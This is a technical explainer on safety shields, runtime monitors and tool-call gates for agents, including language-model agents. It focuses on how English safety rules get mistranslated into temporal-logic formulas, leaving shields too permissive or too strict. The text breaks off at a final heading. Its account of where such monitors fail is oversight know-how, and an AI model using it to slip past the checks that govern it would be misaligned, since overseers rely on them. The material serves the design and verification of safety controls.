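# Safety shields and runtime monitors built from mistranslated constraints

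## What shields and monitors guarantee, and what counts as a mistranslation

A safety shield is software that sits between an agent and its environment and blocks or replaces any action that might make a breach of a formal rule unavoidable. A runtime monitor observes the same events but only reports breaches. The agent may be a robot, an industrial valve controller, or a language model that calls external tools such as a file system or a web service. Shields and monitors are attractive because a person can read a short rule and the small program that applies it, whereas nobody can understand a learned agent's inner workings well enough to predict everything it will do.

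The rule often starts as an ordinary sentence, called the constraint sentence, such as "Never run the blender with the lid off." The intended property, written ψ, is the set of behaviors that whoever wrote the sentence meant to allow. A person or a language model translates the sentence into a formula, called the compiled formula φ, and the software then applies only φ. A mistranslation is a φ that allows a different set of behaviors from ψ.

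### Traces, formulas and safety properties

A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the system, moment by moment. A proposition is a true-or-false statement about one moment, such as "the lid is off" or "the motor is running". Ordinary logic can combine propositions within a moment. Rules about order in time need something more, and the usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It adds a handful of operators:

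- **G p** (always): p holds now and at every later moment. The blender rule is G(off → ¬running), where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".
- **F p** (eventually): p holds now or at some later moment. "The parcel will arrive" is F arrived, with no date attached.
- **X p** (next): p holds at the next moment. "Press the button at the crossing and the wait sign lights a moment later" is G(pressed → X lit).
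- **p U q** (until): q holds at some moment, now or later, and p holds at every moment before that. Take "the caller holds the line until an operator answers" as holding U answered. A caller who hangs up early breaks it, and so does a switchboard where no operator ever answers.
- **p W q** (weak until): the same, without the promise that q ever comes. "No dessert until the plate is empty" is ¬dessert W empty. A child who never finishes and never gets dessert has kept the rule.

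English uses "until" for both U and W, so the translator has to choose between them. The translator also has to count time steps correctly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for agents that learn by trial and error. One of its examples is a hot water tank whose inflow valve, once switched on or off, must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. With one moment per second, the rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), where ∧ means "and". If the valve is open at moment 0 and closed at moment 1, it must still be closed at moments 2 and 3. Without the last term, the formula would look just as plausible but would let the valve reopen a second early.

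Software can enforce only some formulas as events unfold. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treated a property as a set of executions and gave the definitions that are now standard. In a safety property, every violation contains a "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable point and that nothing afterward can repair. Formally, every trace outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set. The blender rule is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo the motor having run with the lid off. The valve rule is also a safety property, as is any demand with a deadline, such as an answer to every request within five time units.

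"The parcel will arrive" is not a safety property, because however long the wait has been, the parcel may still come. Alpern and Schneider called such properties liveness properties and proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example of a mixture is until, written p U q, which combines a safety part (p does not lapse before q) with a liveness part (q does happen). The formula p W q keeps only the safety part. A shield can enforce the safety part, such as keeping a caller on the line until an operator picks up, but it cannot make the operator pick up.

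### Monitors and shields

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict, typically without affecting the run. Because the run is still going on, they argue for three verdicts: false if no continuation could satisfy the formula, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. For G ¬p ("p never happens"), the most common kind of safety rule, the verdict can become false but never true, because p could still happen later. The monitor can at best report that the rule hasn't been violated yet. For F p ("p eventually happens"), the verdict can become true but never false. For ¬p U init ("nothing bad happens before the initialization routine runs"), it can become either true or false. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) add that verdicts can also be inconclusive because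 a monitor typically observes only some of the system's actions and propositions.

Prevention is harder than detection, as *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) notes. It is harder because a shield has to step in before the breach, sometimes long before. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake while it is still on solid ground. In their example of a 100-liter water tank, the shield refuses to open the valve once the level is above 93 liters. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, the inflow can reach two liters a second, and the outflow may be zero, so opening the valve can add six liters before it can close again. To look ahead like this, the shield needs a model of the environment, which can be coarse. Its builder works out the permitted actions from φ and the model together, usually by solving a game against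 the environment.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In preemptive shielding, or pre-shielding, the shield removes the unsafe actions and the agent picks from those that remain. In post-posed shielding, or post-shielding, the agent picks freely, and the shield replaces the action with a safe one if it is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the trade-off. A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the agent but needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning, but someone has to decide on the substitute action. In the software library described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the user chooses the substitute, which might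 be braking, doing nothing, or the least risky action available.

For language-model agents, the corresponding device is a tool-call gate, which allows or refuses each call to an external tool. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the theory of runtime enforcement to tool-using agents and lists, among existing systems, interceptors that allow or block a call before it executes. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) built one whose rules are short logical statements over recorded facts about each tool. One example rule denies any tool that can both run shell commands and access the network. Someone still has to translate an English policy into a formal rule, and can mistranslate it, even though the rule language is not LTL.

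### What the guarantee covers

The correctness statement of Alshiekh and colleagues runs as follows. Let f(s) be the label of a state s, meaning the facts about s that the shield reads. Take any trace s₀a₀s₁a₁… that the environment, the shield and the agent can produce together. Then the labeled sequence (f(s₀),a₀)(f(s₁),a₁)… belongs to L(φ), the set of traces that φ allows, and the shield leaves the agent at least one action at every step. The proof rests on the way the shield picks actions. It permits only those that lead to states from which it can go on avoiding a breach, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. A run can therefore break φ only after the environment has done something the model excludes. In one line:

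*If the environment model and the propositions are right, every run satisfies φ.*

A second result, minimal interference, limits which actions the shield can remove. The shield removes an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, taking that action leaves a nonzero chance of breaking φ no matter what the agent does next.

The review by Könighofer and colleagues states that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Nor can a shield that keeps the system out of every state labeled "collision" ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that detects broken assumptions about the environment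 during operation and repairs its specification. This helps when the world departs from the model, but a φ that was wrong from the start may not produce any such departure, in which case nothing triggers the repair.

Könighofer and colleagues also describe a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for settings where no action is free of risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the standard probabilistic shields, which judge each action locally, do not keep the overall risk under a chosen bound. They also prove that no shield can both keep that bound and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose chance sends the agent down one of two branches, each with its own risky action, and the risk budget covers either action but not both. The shield has information only about the branch the agent is on. If it allows the risky action on both branches,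 it can exceed the bound. If it forbids one, it interferes with an agent that would have taken only that risk. Mistranslation remains a problem under a probabilistic guarantee because the formula still determines which states count as bad.

The constraint sentence appears in none of these statements. Pranger and Könighofer's tool takes its safety property from the user, along with the environment model and a function that maps observations to states of the model, and the guarantee applies only once these are supplied. Neither the sentence nor ψ appears in the theorem or its premises, so the proof is equally valid for a wrong φ. Getting from "every run satisfies φ" to "every run is one the author meant to allow" requires the further premise that L(φ) lies inside ψ. Constructing a shield neither supplies nor tests that premise.

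### Three kinds of error

Since ψ and L(φ) are both sets of traces, they can differ in only three ways. In a permissive error, φ allows everything in ψ and something more. In a strict error, φ allows only part of ψ and nothing outside it. In a mixed error, φ allows some traces that ψ forbids and forbids some that ψ allows. One misplaced operator in the blender rule, G(off → ¬running), is enough for each:

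| Compiled formula | Slip | Effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| off → ¬running | G missing | The rule covers only the first moment; after that the blender may run uncovered | Permissive |
| G(off → G ¬running) | G added | Once the lid has come off, the motor may never run again | Strict |
| G(off → X ¬running) | X added | The motor may run at the moment the lid comes off, and may not run at the moment the lid goes back on | Mixed |

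Under a strict error, every run still lies inside ψ, so the protection holds, but the guarantee of minimal interference fails because the shield blocks actions the author would allow. Under a permissive error, the shield blocks only actions that should be blocked, but some runs that satisfy φ are ones the author wanted to prevent. A mixed error breaks both guarantees and is hard to diagnose, because someone who notices the needless blocking may conclude that the rule is, if anything, too strict.

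The classification gives the direction of an error but not its size. Two formulas may differ only on traces that the system cannot produce, in which case the mistake is harmless unless the shield is moved to a different machine. In the water tank example, the LTL formula requires a level above 0 and below 100 liters, but the automaton from which Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield accepts only levels from 1 to 99. The automaton therefore rejects a level of half a liter, which satisfies the formula. This is a strict error relative to the formula, but it is minor and on the side of caution.

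Two other faults can cause the same accident without any mistranslation. First, the original sentence may omit a hazard. "Never run the blender with the lid off" does not cover a spoon left in the jar, so even a perfect translation won't cover it, and the sentence itself needs to be improved. Second, the formula may be correct but receive false inputs, for example if a stuck sensor reports that the lid is on when it is off.

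A tool-call gate can fail because its facts are wrong, as with a stuck sensor, or because its rules are wrong, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. Ravindran and Deochake warn that a tool's description may omit capabilities or understate side effects. They tested their gate on 16 tools, 8 of them malicious variants that kept the benign originals' descriptions. When deciding which tools to admit, their logical rules did best with combined evidence from descriptions, system calls and observed effects, reaching 88% accuracy. Analyzing the source code exposed more high-risk behavior but also led the gate to block more harmless tools. In a separate test of 20 scenarios of tools in use, the full rule set classified every scenario correctly. Performance fell substantially when they deleted the rules about combinations of tools and about mismatches between declared and actual behavior.

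Whether an error is a mistranslation or a measurement fault depends on whether φ contains the proposition the author meant. If the author meant "the lid is locked" and φ contains "the lid is on", the error is a mistranslation, even with a flawless sensor. If φ contains the right proposition but the code that evaluates it computes the wrong value, the translation is correct and the fault is in the measurement.

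Somebody translates a rule from a sentence into φ, and a tool compiles φ into the table of permitted actions that the shield applies. Somebody should check φ against ψ before the shield runs, because a wrong φ leaves the hazard open or interferes with wanted behavior. After the run, somebody judges the record, which lists only breaches of φ. People can learn what to look for in the check only from the ways in which a running rule goes wrong.

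## Turning the sentence into a formula: which errors occur and how often

Translating a safety rule takes several small decisions, and a translator can get any of them wrong and still produce a formula that looks fine. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) shows these decisions well because it includes the intermediate stages. It describes a shield for household robots that took their plans from GPT-4. A designer wrote the rules in English, GPT-4 translated each one into LTL, and the shield joined the formulas with "and" and stopped any action that would violate the combined formula.

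### From sentence to formula

Their worked example is "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge." The translation goes like this:

1. GPT-4 picks out the words that refer to things: "pie", "fish" and "fridge".
2. The system ties each phrase to an entry on a fixed list of known objects. It compares numerical summaries of their meanings and takes the closest match, so "fish" becomes salmon.
3. GPT-4 translates the sentence with letters in place of the things. "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" becomes ¬grabbed(A) U in(B, C).
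4. The system puts the objects back, which gives ¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer).

Step 3 determines the operators and their scope, which is the part of the run each operator covers. "Never pick up phone" needs one G, at the front. "If you open A, you can never open B after that" needs two, as in G(open(A) → G ¬open(B)). The outer G applies the rule whenever A opens, and the inner G keeps B banned from then on. The pie rule needs no G, because "until" already covers the run from its start.

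One of the finished formula's two faults is that the operator U requires the fish to eventually go into cold storage, which the sentence does not. A robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone obeys the sentence but violates the formula, which is a strict error. The weak until operator, W, would have been correct. This mistake may be limited to the illustration, since the examples in GPT-4's prompt use W for the same wording, as does the formula that Yang and colleagues print for "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf".

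The other fault is that the formula says "freezer" instead of "fridge". Either the matching step or whoever drew the figure probably picked the wrong appliance. "Freezer" is less likely to be the simulator's name for the fridge, because the paper's sample program for the task "Put salmon in Fridge" says "fridge" throughout. In a kitchen that has both, this causes a mixed error. The robot may take the pie once the salmon is in the freezer, but not when the salmon is in the fridge, where the designer wanted it.

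The prompt also contains a mistranslation. It pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with ¬grabbed(A) W at(B), which means "don't pick up A until you are at B". The correct formula is ¬at(B) W grabbed(A), with the order reversed. The next example in the prompt gets the order right. Models imitate such examples, so one bad pair could lead to many mistranslated rules.

Yang and colleagues measured how mistranslation affects safety and task success. They ran the robot agent on simulated household tasks with one to five rules each, once with GPT-4's raw formulas and once after LTL experts had reviewed them. When every rule concerned visits to rooms, the review raised the safety rate from 84% to 100% and the task success rate from 76% to 98%. With more varied rules about objects, safety rose from 94% to 100% and success from 88% to 98%. The wrong formulas therefore both let violations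 through and kept the agent from completing some tasks. The 100% deserves some caution, because the experiment counted a run as unsafe when it entered a state that the automaton built from the formulas marks as invalid, so a mistake that the experts overlooked would not have shown up.

### Errors that recur

The same few mistakes turn up in studies of people and of language models. Some rows of the table use sentences from those studies, and others illustrate a reported mistake with a shorter rule.

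| Error | Constraint sentence | Intended formula | Wrong formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U for W | Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge | ¬pie W fish_in | ¬pie U fish_in | Strict |
| "Be" read as "enter" | Never be on the crossing while the light is red | G(red → ¬on) | G((¬on ∧ X on) → X ¬red) | Permissive |
| Reversed polarity | Basic economy flights cannot be modified | G(basic → ¬modify) | G(¬basic → ¬modify) | Mixed |
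| Dropped exception | Manual override is permitted except during EMCON | G(permitted ↔ ¬emcon) | G(¬emcon → permitted) | Permissive |
| Missing G | Once you hold the paint, never go into the nursery again | G(paint → G ¬nursery) | G(paint → ¬nursery) | Permissive |
| Wrong proposition | No request shall be granted | G ¬granted | G ¬request | Mixed |
| Too many actions | Get confirmation before changing a booking | G(change → confirmed) | G((change ∨ look_up) → confirmed) | Strict |

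The confusion of "be" with "enter" appears in a survey by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) of how students and researchers understand LTL. The expected translation of "Blue will turn on", said of a light, was F blue, but some people wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, which requires the light to be off first. Greenman and colleagues call that a reasonable reading, and the difference matters little for a light on a panel. It matters more at the crossing, where a robot that enters on green may stop halfway and still be there when the light turns red.

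The EMCON row shortens a case from Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. EMCON is one of two special conditions under which a requirement they tested forbids operators to have manual override. An "if … then" formula can be false only when its "if" part is true. The "if" part of the wrong formula is false during EMCON, so the formula holds whatever the system does, even if it gives operators manual override.

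When a formula loses an exception to a permission, the shield allows a hazard that the exception banned, but losing an exception to a ban makes the shield too strict. For example, if "no entry except for staff" loses "except for staff", the shield locks out the staff. A reviewer who knows only that the translator tends to lose exceptions therefore can't tell whether the shield will be too lax or too strict.

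Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) gave *LTLGUARD*, their translator built on small open models, the sentence "No request shall be granted" along with two others, and it returned a formula that forbids requests rather than grants. They also saw "Every message is eventually delivered" translated as GF delivered instead of G(message → F delivered). The wrong formula requires deliveries to keep happening forever, even if nobody sends anything.

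### How often people get it wrong

Greenman and colleagues started their project after a research talk in which a roboticist's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience caught. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, to find out where people stumble. Three further rounds then measured how often people went wrong in each direction:

| Round | Participants | English-to-LTL questions each | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
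|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students in an applied logic course | 5 | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 2 | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 11 students, thinking aloud | 5 | 47% | 24% |

A formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one. The most common error was a missing (or occasionally extra) G, with 64 cases over the three rounds.

These percentages don't measure how often a working engineer makes errors. Greenman and colleagues chose the questions that had produced the most misconceptions in the first round, and the students were supposed to check only the grammar of their formulas, not the meaning. Nineteen of the recorded errors were "reasonable variants" like the one about the blue light. Still, the sentences were short, and more than a quarter of the researchers' answers were wrong.

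The right-hand column matters for any system that relies on a person to approve formulas, as Yang and colleagues' does. They cite this survey for the point that checking a formula is easier than writing one. It is easier by roughly half, but people make different mistakes when reading formulas than when writing them. Participants confused U with W in only 2 of the formulas they wrote, but in 34 answers when they put formulas into English and in 40 when they judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. A reviewer shown ¬pie U fish_in is therefore quite likely to read it as the weak version and approve it.

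### How often language models get it wrong

Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from seven real specification documents and gave each one five times to each of six language models, producing 450 formulas. The models included GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The prompt contained two worked examples, and the researchers judged every formula by hand.

The paper doesn't state how many of the 450 formulas were wrong, but its success rates imply about a quarter. The rates for each requirement give 114 wrong formulas and the rates for each model give 117 (the two sets don't quite agree). The best model on a first attempt, GPT 5.2, got 83% right, and the weakest, GPT 5-mini, got 63%. Stronger models have come out since and would probably do better.

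The wrong formulas carry 137 error marks between them, because some have more than one fault:

| Error | Marks |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement missing | 32 |
| Badly formulated proposition | 29 |
| Formula may come out true under violating conditions | 23 |
| Missing temporal operator | 18 |
| Defines propositions that the formula never uses | 12 |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 |
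| Adds an implication that the requirement lacks | 7 |
| Misused operator | 6 |
| Wrong syntax | 2 |

Not all of these errors would matter to a shield. An unused proposition changes nothing, and "connection unsuccessful" works as well as ¬successful if whoever connects the sensors defines it properly. The worrying ones are the 23 formulas that may be true even when the requirement is violated, because a shield would then allow what the requirement forbids. They make up about a fifth of the failures.

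Failures clustered on particular sentences. The models got the override requirement right on only 17% of first attempts, and got 27% on a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while everyone else may only listen. For the call requirement, they often wrote a rule for the caller and omitted the listeners, or the reverse. Yet on one requirement that the researchers had rated hard, every model was right every time, apparently because the requirement's wording maps neatly onto "if" and "until". *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) similarly reports that, on a benchmark of 1,475 formulas, success fell as formulas grew larger and their temporal operators nested more deeply. The length of the English sentence predicted success less consistently.

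Translations can also go wrong when a sentence leaves its timing implicit. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. Given no examples, it translated 49 correctly. One incorrect formula required an output to be correct at the instant the system entered a mode, a condition that was not in the original requirement.

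#### Valid syntax, wrong meaning

Translators now usually produce grammatical formulas, which software can check automatically, but the formulas often have the wrong meaning. Andresel and colleagues tested their translator on 36 difficult sentences, after removing near copies of those sentences from its examples. Its formulas were valid LTL 97.2% of the time and correct 50.0% of the time. In a separate test on 70 sentences, they gave one model the LTL grammar and constrained its output to follow it. Valid formulas rose from 95.7% to 97.1%, but correct ones fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. Adding relevant worked examples raised the share of correct formulas to 75.7%.

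Formulas can pass slightly deeper automatic checks and still have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator on more than 200,000 requirements and rewarded it for formulas that are satisfiable (some trace obeys them) and non-trivial (some trace breaks them). On requirements it had not seen, 86% of its formulas passed both checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. A formula about the freezer can pass both checks even if the requirement was about the fridge. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in PDDL, a language for planning problems. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. They give most of the survey's main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies.

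Some of the apparent errors come from ambiguous English. For "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually," the 36-sentence benchmark's reference formula is G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), which applies whenever at least one of a and b is false. Andresel and colleagues' translator produced G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), which applies only when both are false. If any plausible reading counts as correct, the translator's score rises from 50.0% to 63.9%. That is a fair way to judge the translator, but the lower figure is more relevant to a shield, because the shield will enforce only one reading, which may not be the one the rule's writer intended.

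The same experiment shows how strongly examples influence a translator. The system gave the benchmark's answer when its stored examples included a near copy of this sentence, and when the researchers changed the formula stored with that copy, the output changed to match. Examples can therefore teach a translator the house style, but they could also spread an error like the one in the Safety Chip prompt.

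#### The best results so far

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores, 96.4% on one test set and 100% on another. In its system, language models propose four formulas, and a program finds traces that satisfy some of the formulas but not others. Other model calls judge which of those traces fit the sentence, and the first models revise their formulas.

Saha and colleagues had cleaned both sets. They removed wrong and trivial reference formulas from four standard benchmarks, and found that 76 of the 100 test items in one of them also appeared in the training data. They then dropped 60 sentences with ambiguous timing from two of the sets. For example, "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there" may or may not rule out an early visit to AP2. With those sentences included, the same system scored 87.8% and 75.8%. Without them, simply prompting a model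 with five examples reached 93.4% and 97.4%. Modern models are evidently very good at translating short, unambiguous sentences.

Real rules are often much longer than the sentences in these sets. Sentences in one set average nine words, while sections of Virginia's driving code average 273. Saha and colleagues had four model configurations translate both, and all four formulas meant the same thing 86.7% of the time for the short sentences but 25.0% of the time for the driving code. They found that the main obstacle in the driving code was vocabulary. The law on aggressive driving lists several distinct offenses, but the available propositions didn't cover them, so the system produced G ¬aggressive_driving. Whoever defines that proposition still has to specify what counts as aggressive driving.

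### From company policy to tool-call gate

Rules for tool-using agents usually come from policy documents. The standard test bed is τ²-bench, in which a language model acts as a customer-service agent that must follow a written policy while using tools to look up and change records. Its airline part has 50 tasks and its retail part has 114. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a policy into a tool-call gate.

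A NOMOS rule is much simpler than an LTL formula. It has a type, a list of the tools it governs, a condition, an identifier and the policy sentence it came from. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition on the tool that updates a reservation's flights, with the condition that the cabin is basic economy. The condition must come from a fixed list that people prepare in advance. The list has 34 entries across three τ²-bench domains.

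The translator makes much the same decisions as for the robot. It has to tie each phrase to a condition and set the rule's scope by listing the tools it covers. Instead of temporal operators, it chooses between two types of rule. A prohibition blocks a tool while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a tool until its condition holds. The choice matters most when the gate can't establish whether the condition holds, because a precondition then blocks the call (it fails closed) and a prohibition lets it through (it fails open).

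Compilation has four passes. First, a program splits the policy into clauses. Then gemma-4, an open language model with 26 billion parameters, generates rules for each clause five times. Another program checks these rules against the list of available tools, repairs or rejects the ones that cannot work, and keeps those that appear in a majority of the five attempts. The last pass writes out the rules with a record of every change. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely, and in one domain it reversed them, so they blocked exactly what the policy permitted. The reversals stopped after Yu and colleagues had the model write every rule as "block when …" and let the program derive the rule's type.

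Among the raw proposals, 29 of 79 for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer had structural defects:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule covers all tools and the compiler cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Condition depends on an input that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Confirmation rule also covers tools that only look things up | 5 | 0 |
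| Rule blocks the very tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

Every defective rule named real tools and would have run, but incorrectly. A larger model did better, but 6 of its 91 proposals still depended on an input that the tool doesn't take.

The counts include repeats because the model went through each policy five times, and merging duplicates left only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. The counts are also weak evidence of how many rules had the wrong meaning. A structural check can establish that a rule is able to work, but Yu and colleagues are clear that it cannot establish that the chosen condition matches the meaning of the clause. Any number of the 50 airline proposals without a structural defect might still enforce the wrong thing.

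### Accuracy scores and the direction of error

Almost none of these accuracy figures show whether the wrong formulas were permissive, strict or mixed, although the usual scoring method already computes this. To check whether a formula φ is equivalent to a reference, the software that Quansah and Bonnah use runs one test for permissive faults (traces that φ allows and the reference forbids) and another for strict faults (traces that φ forbids and the reference allows). The formula counts as wrong if either test finds a fault, and the published score combines the two kinds.

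A test can also miss one kind of error. The Virginia driving code has no reference formulas, so for each translated section Saha and colleagues generated a short trace that breaks the formula and asked human raters whether it also breaks the law. The raters said it did for 89 of the 106 sections. This test can expose a formula that is too strict, because the raters will notice when it forbids something legal, but not one that is too permissive, because nobody checks what the formula allows.

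One of the translations they present as a success shows the difference. The law requires drivers to pull over and stop for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit. The formula expresses this with F, "eventually", which has no deadline. A driver who ignores the ambulance and pulls over an hour later for some other reason satisfies the formula. Every trace that violates the formula may well be a genuine offense, but the formula would still be useless for getting cars out of an ambulance's way.

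Few papers report these error rates, but some results are available for AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that constrain agents. Yu and colleagues quote a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for AgentSpec rules that a language model wrote for robot-like agents. If those terms have their usual meaning, nearly everything the rules flagged was a real hazard, but they missed almost three hazards in ten. Most of the errors were therefore permissive, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

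For someone choosing a translator, the direction of its errors can matter more than its overall score. Suppose two translators each get 90 rules out of 100 right, but one makes only strict errors and the other only permissive ones. Users of the first will find that the robot refuses to do things, and they will complain. The second will produce a shield that works smoothly but leaves ten hazards unguarded.

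The more rules a translator handles, the less likely it is to get them all right. A translator that gets 83% of formulas right, as GPT 5.2 did, has about a 16% chance of getting ten rules all right, if its errors are independent. At 96.4%, the chance is still only 69%. When a shield joins its rules with "and", a strict error in any one rule always carries over to the whole set, because no other rule can restore what that one bans. A permissive error does no harm if another rule bans the same behavior, but it then stays hidden until somebody removes or relaxes that other rule.

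## Compiling the formula: how one error changes what is allowed

The program that turns φ into the shield's table of permitted actions preserves any mistake in φ. The effect of the mistake is hard to predict from the formula. One wrong word can allow one extra action, stop a robot from moving, or leave every action permitted.

### How a program computes a shield

The method that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced has four steps:

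1. The program turns φ into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace moment by moment and remembers only what the formula needs. For "never p", it has one state for "not broken yet" and one for "broken", with no way back.
2. It combines the automaton with the environment model. Each state of this product pairs a situation in the world with a state of the automaton.
3. It treats the product as a game. The agent picks an action, and the environment makes the worst response that the model permits.
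4. It finds the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid a breach forever, however the environment plays.

The last step is a short loop. Let W₀ be the set of product states in which the rule is unbroken. Each round keeps only the states where the agent still has a safe move:

*Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action in s leads into Wₖ, whatever the environment does}*

The loop stops when a round removes nothing. The remaining set, W, is the winning region, and in each of its states the shield allows

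*{a : every environment response to a leads into W}*

Könighofer and colleagues run the loop by collecting dangerous states instead of discarding them, and note that it takes time proportional to the size of the graph. In their example, a delivery drone flies between buildings in the wind. The cells that contain buildings are unsafe from the start. The first round adds the cells where the wind can push the drone into a building whatever the drone does, and later rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

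For the water tank described earlier, the automaton has six states and the model distinguishes 100 water levels. With one extra state for a breach and one for anything the model excludes, the game has 6 × 100 + 2 = 602 states. The shield's table forbids, for example, closing the valve when the level is between three and four liters, because the three-second rule would then keep it closed while the tank lost up to a liter a second. The state for excluded events counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work when the model holds.

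### One crossing, five formulas

In a smaller example, where every action can be followed, a robot has to get from A to B over a crossing, C. At A and C it can choose "stay" or "forward", and at B it can only stay. After each choice, the robot and the light update at the same time. An off light stays off or turns amber, amber always turns red, and red stays red or goes off. The constraint sentence is "Do not be on the crossing while the light is red."

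Three positions and three light settings make nine states, and one of them, (C, red), is the hazard. The other eight contain 13 state-action pairs, each a state and an action available in it. Six are at A, three are at B, and four are at C with the light off or amber.

The correct formula is G ¬(on ∧ red). Its automaton remembers only whether the rule has been broken, so the game has the same nine states, with (C, red) as the breach. The loop finishes after one round, because each of the other eight states has at least one safe action. The shield blocks three pairs:

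- **Forward from A at amber.** The robot would arrive just as the light turned red.
- **Forward from A at red.** The light might go off in time, but it might not.
- **Staying on the crossing at amber.** The light is about to turn red.

That leaves 10 of the 13. The table compares this shield with shields built from four wrong formulas. "None" marks a state where the formula is already violated.

| State | Correct rule | Arrival rule | Off-only rule | Red-only rule | Eventual-exit rule |
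|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, off | stay, forward | stay, forward | stay | stay | stay, forward |
| A, amber | stay | stay | stay | stay, forward | stay, forward |
| A, red | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay, forward |
| C, off | stay, forward | stay, forward | forward | none | stay, forward |
| C, amber | forward | stay, forward | none | none | stay, forward |
| B, off | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay |
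| B, amber | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| B, red | stay | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| Pairs allowed | 10 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 13 |

The arrival rule, G((¬on ∧ X on) → X ¬red), repeats the earlier mistake of reading "be" as "enter". Its automaton must also store whether the robot was on the crossing at the previous step. Because the rule covers only arrivals, the shield no longer blocks "stay" at (C, amber). This raises the number of allowed actions by only one, to 11, but the added action leads directly to the hazard. The shield then lets the robot stand on the crossing for as long as the light stays red.

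The off-only rule is "Do not be on the crossing unless the light is off", or G(on → off). Its shield blocks "forward" at A under every light, because the light may turn amber during the step onto the crossing, which would violate the formula. The robot therefore can't cross from A even when the light is off, although a reader would expect the rule to allow this, since it sounds like a cautious version of the original. One of the shield's seven remaining pairs, "forward" at (C, off), is useless because the robot can never reach that state from A.

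The red-only rule, "Be on the crossing only at red", or G(on → red), reverses the polarity of the original. It forbids the robot from being on the crossing when the light is off or amber. Under this formula, the robot can safely leave A only at amber, because red is certain to follow. It must then move forward again immediately, since the light might go off. The shield enforces the formula as designed, so every route it allows to B goes through the hazard.

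The eventual-exit rule is "If on the crossing at red, eventually leave", or G((on ∧ red) → F ¬on). The robot can always leave on its next step, so nothing it has done so far can make the rule impossible to satisfy. The shield therefore allows all 13 pairs, as well as both actions in the hazard state.

#### What the counts can and cannot reveal

When both shields are computed this way from the same environment model, a shield built from a φ stricter than the intended property never allows an action that the correct shield blocks, because every strategy that satisfies φ also satisfies the intended property. If φ is more permissive, the shield never blocks an action that the correct one allows. If φ is stricter in some respects and more permissive in others, the shield can wrongly block some actions and wrongly allow others, and these errors partly cancel in the count of allowed actions.

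The off-only and red-only rules both allow seven of the 13 pairs. The off-only rule loses three of the correct ten. The red-only rule loses four and adds one, the step onto the crossing at amber. Judged by the count alone, the two shields would seem equally cautious, but the off-only shield keeps the robot at home while the red-only shield sends it out at red. The percentage of actions that a shield blocks is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

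A low count doesn't prove that the formula is wrong. Suppose the model also allowed the light to jump straight from off to red. The correct formula would then allow 8 pairs, and the robot could never leave A, because stepping out would never be safe. The correct shield lets the robot cross only because the model guarantees an amber phase. If a robot never moves, its builder has to check both the formula and the model.

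### Formulas that no monitor can check

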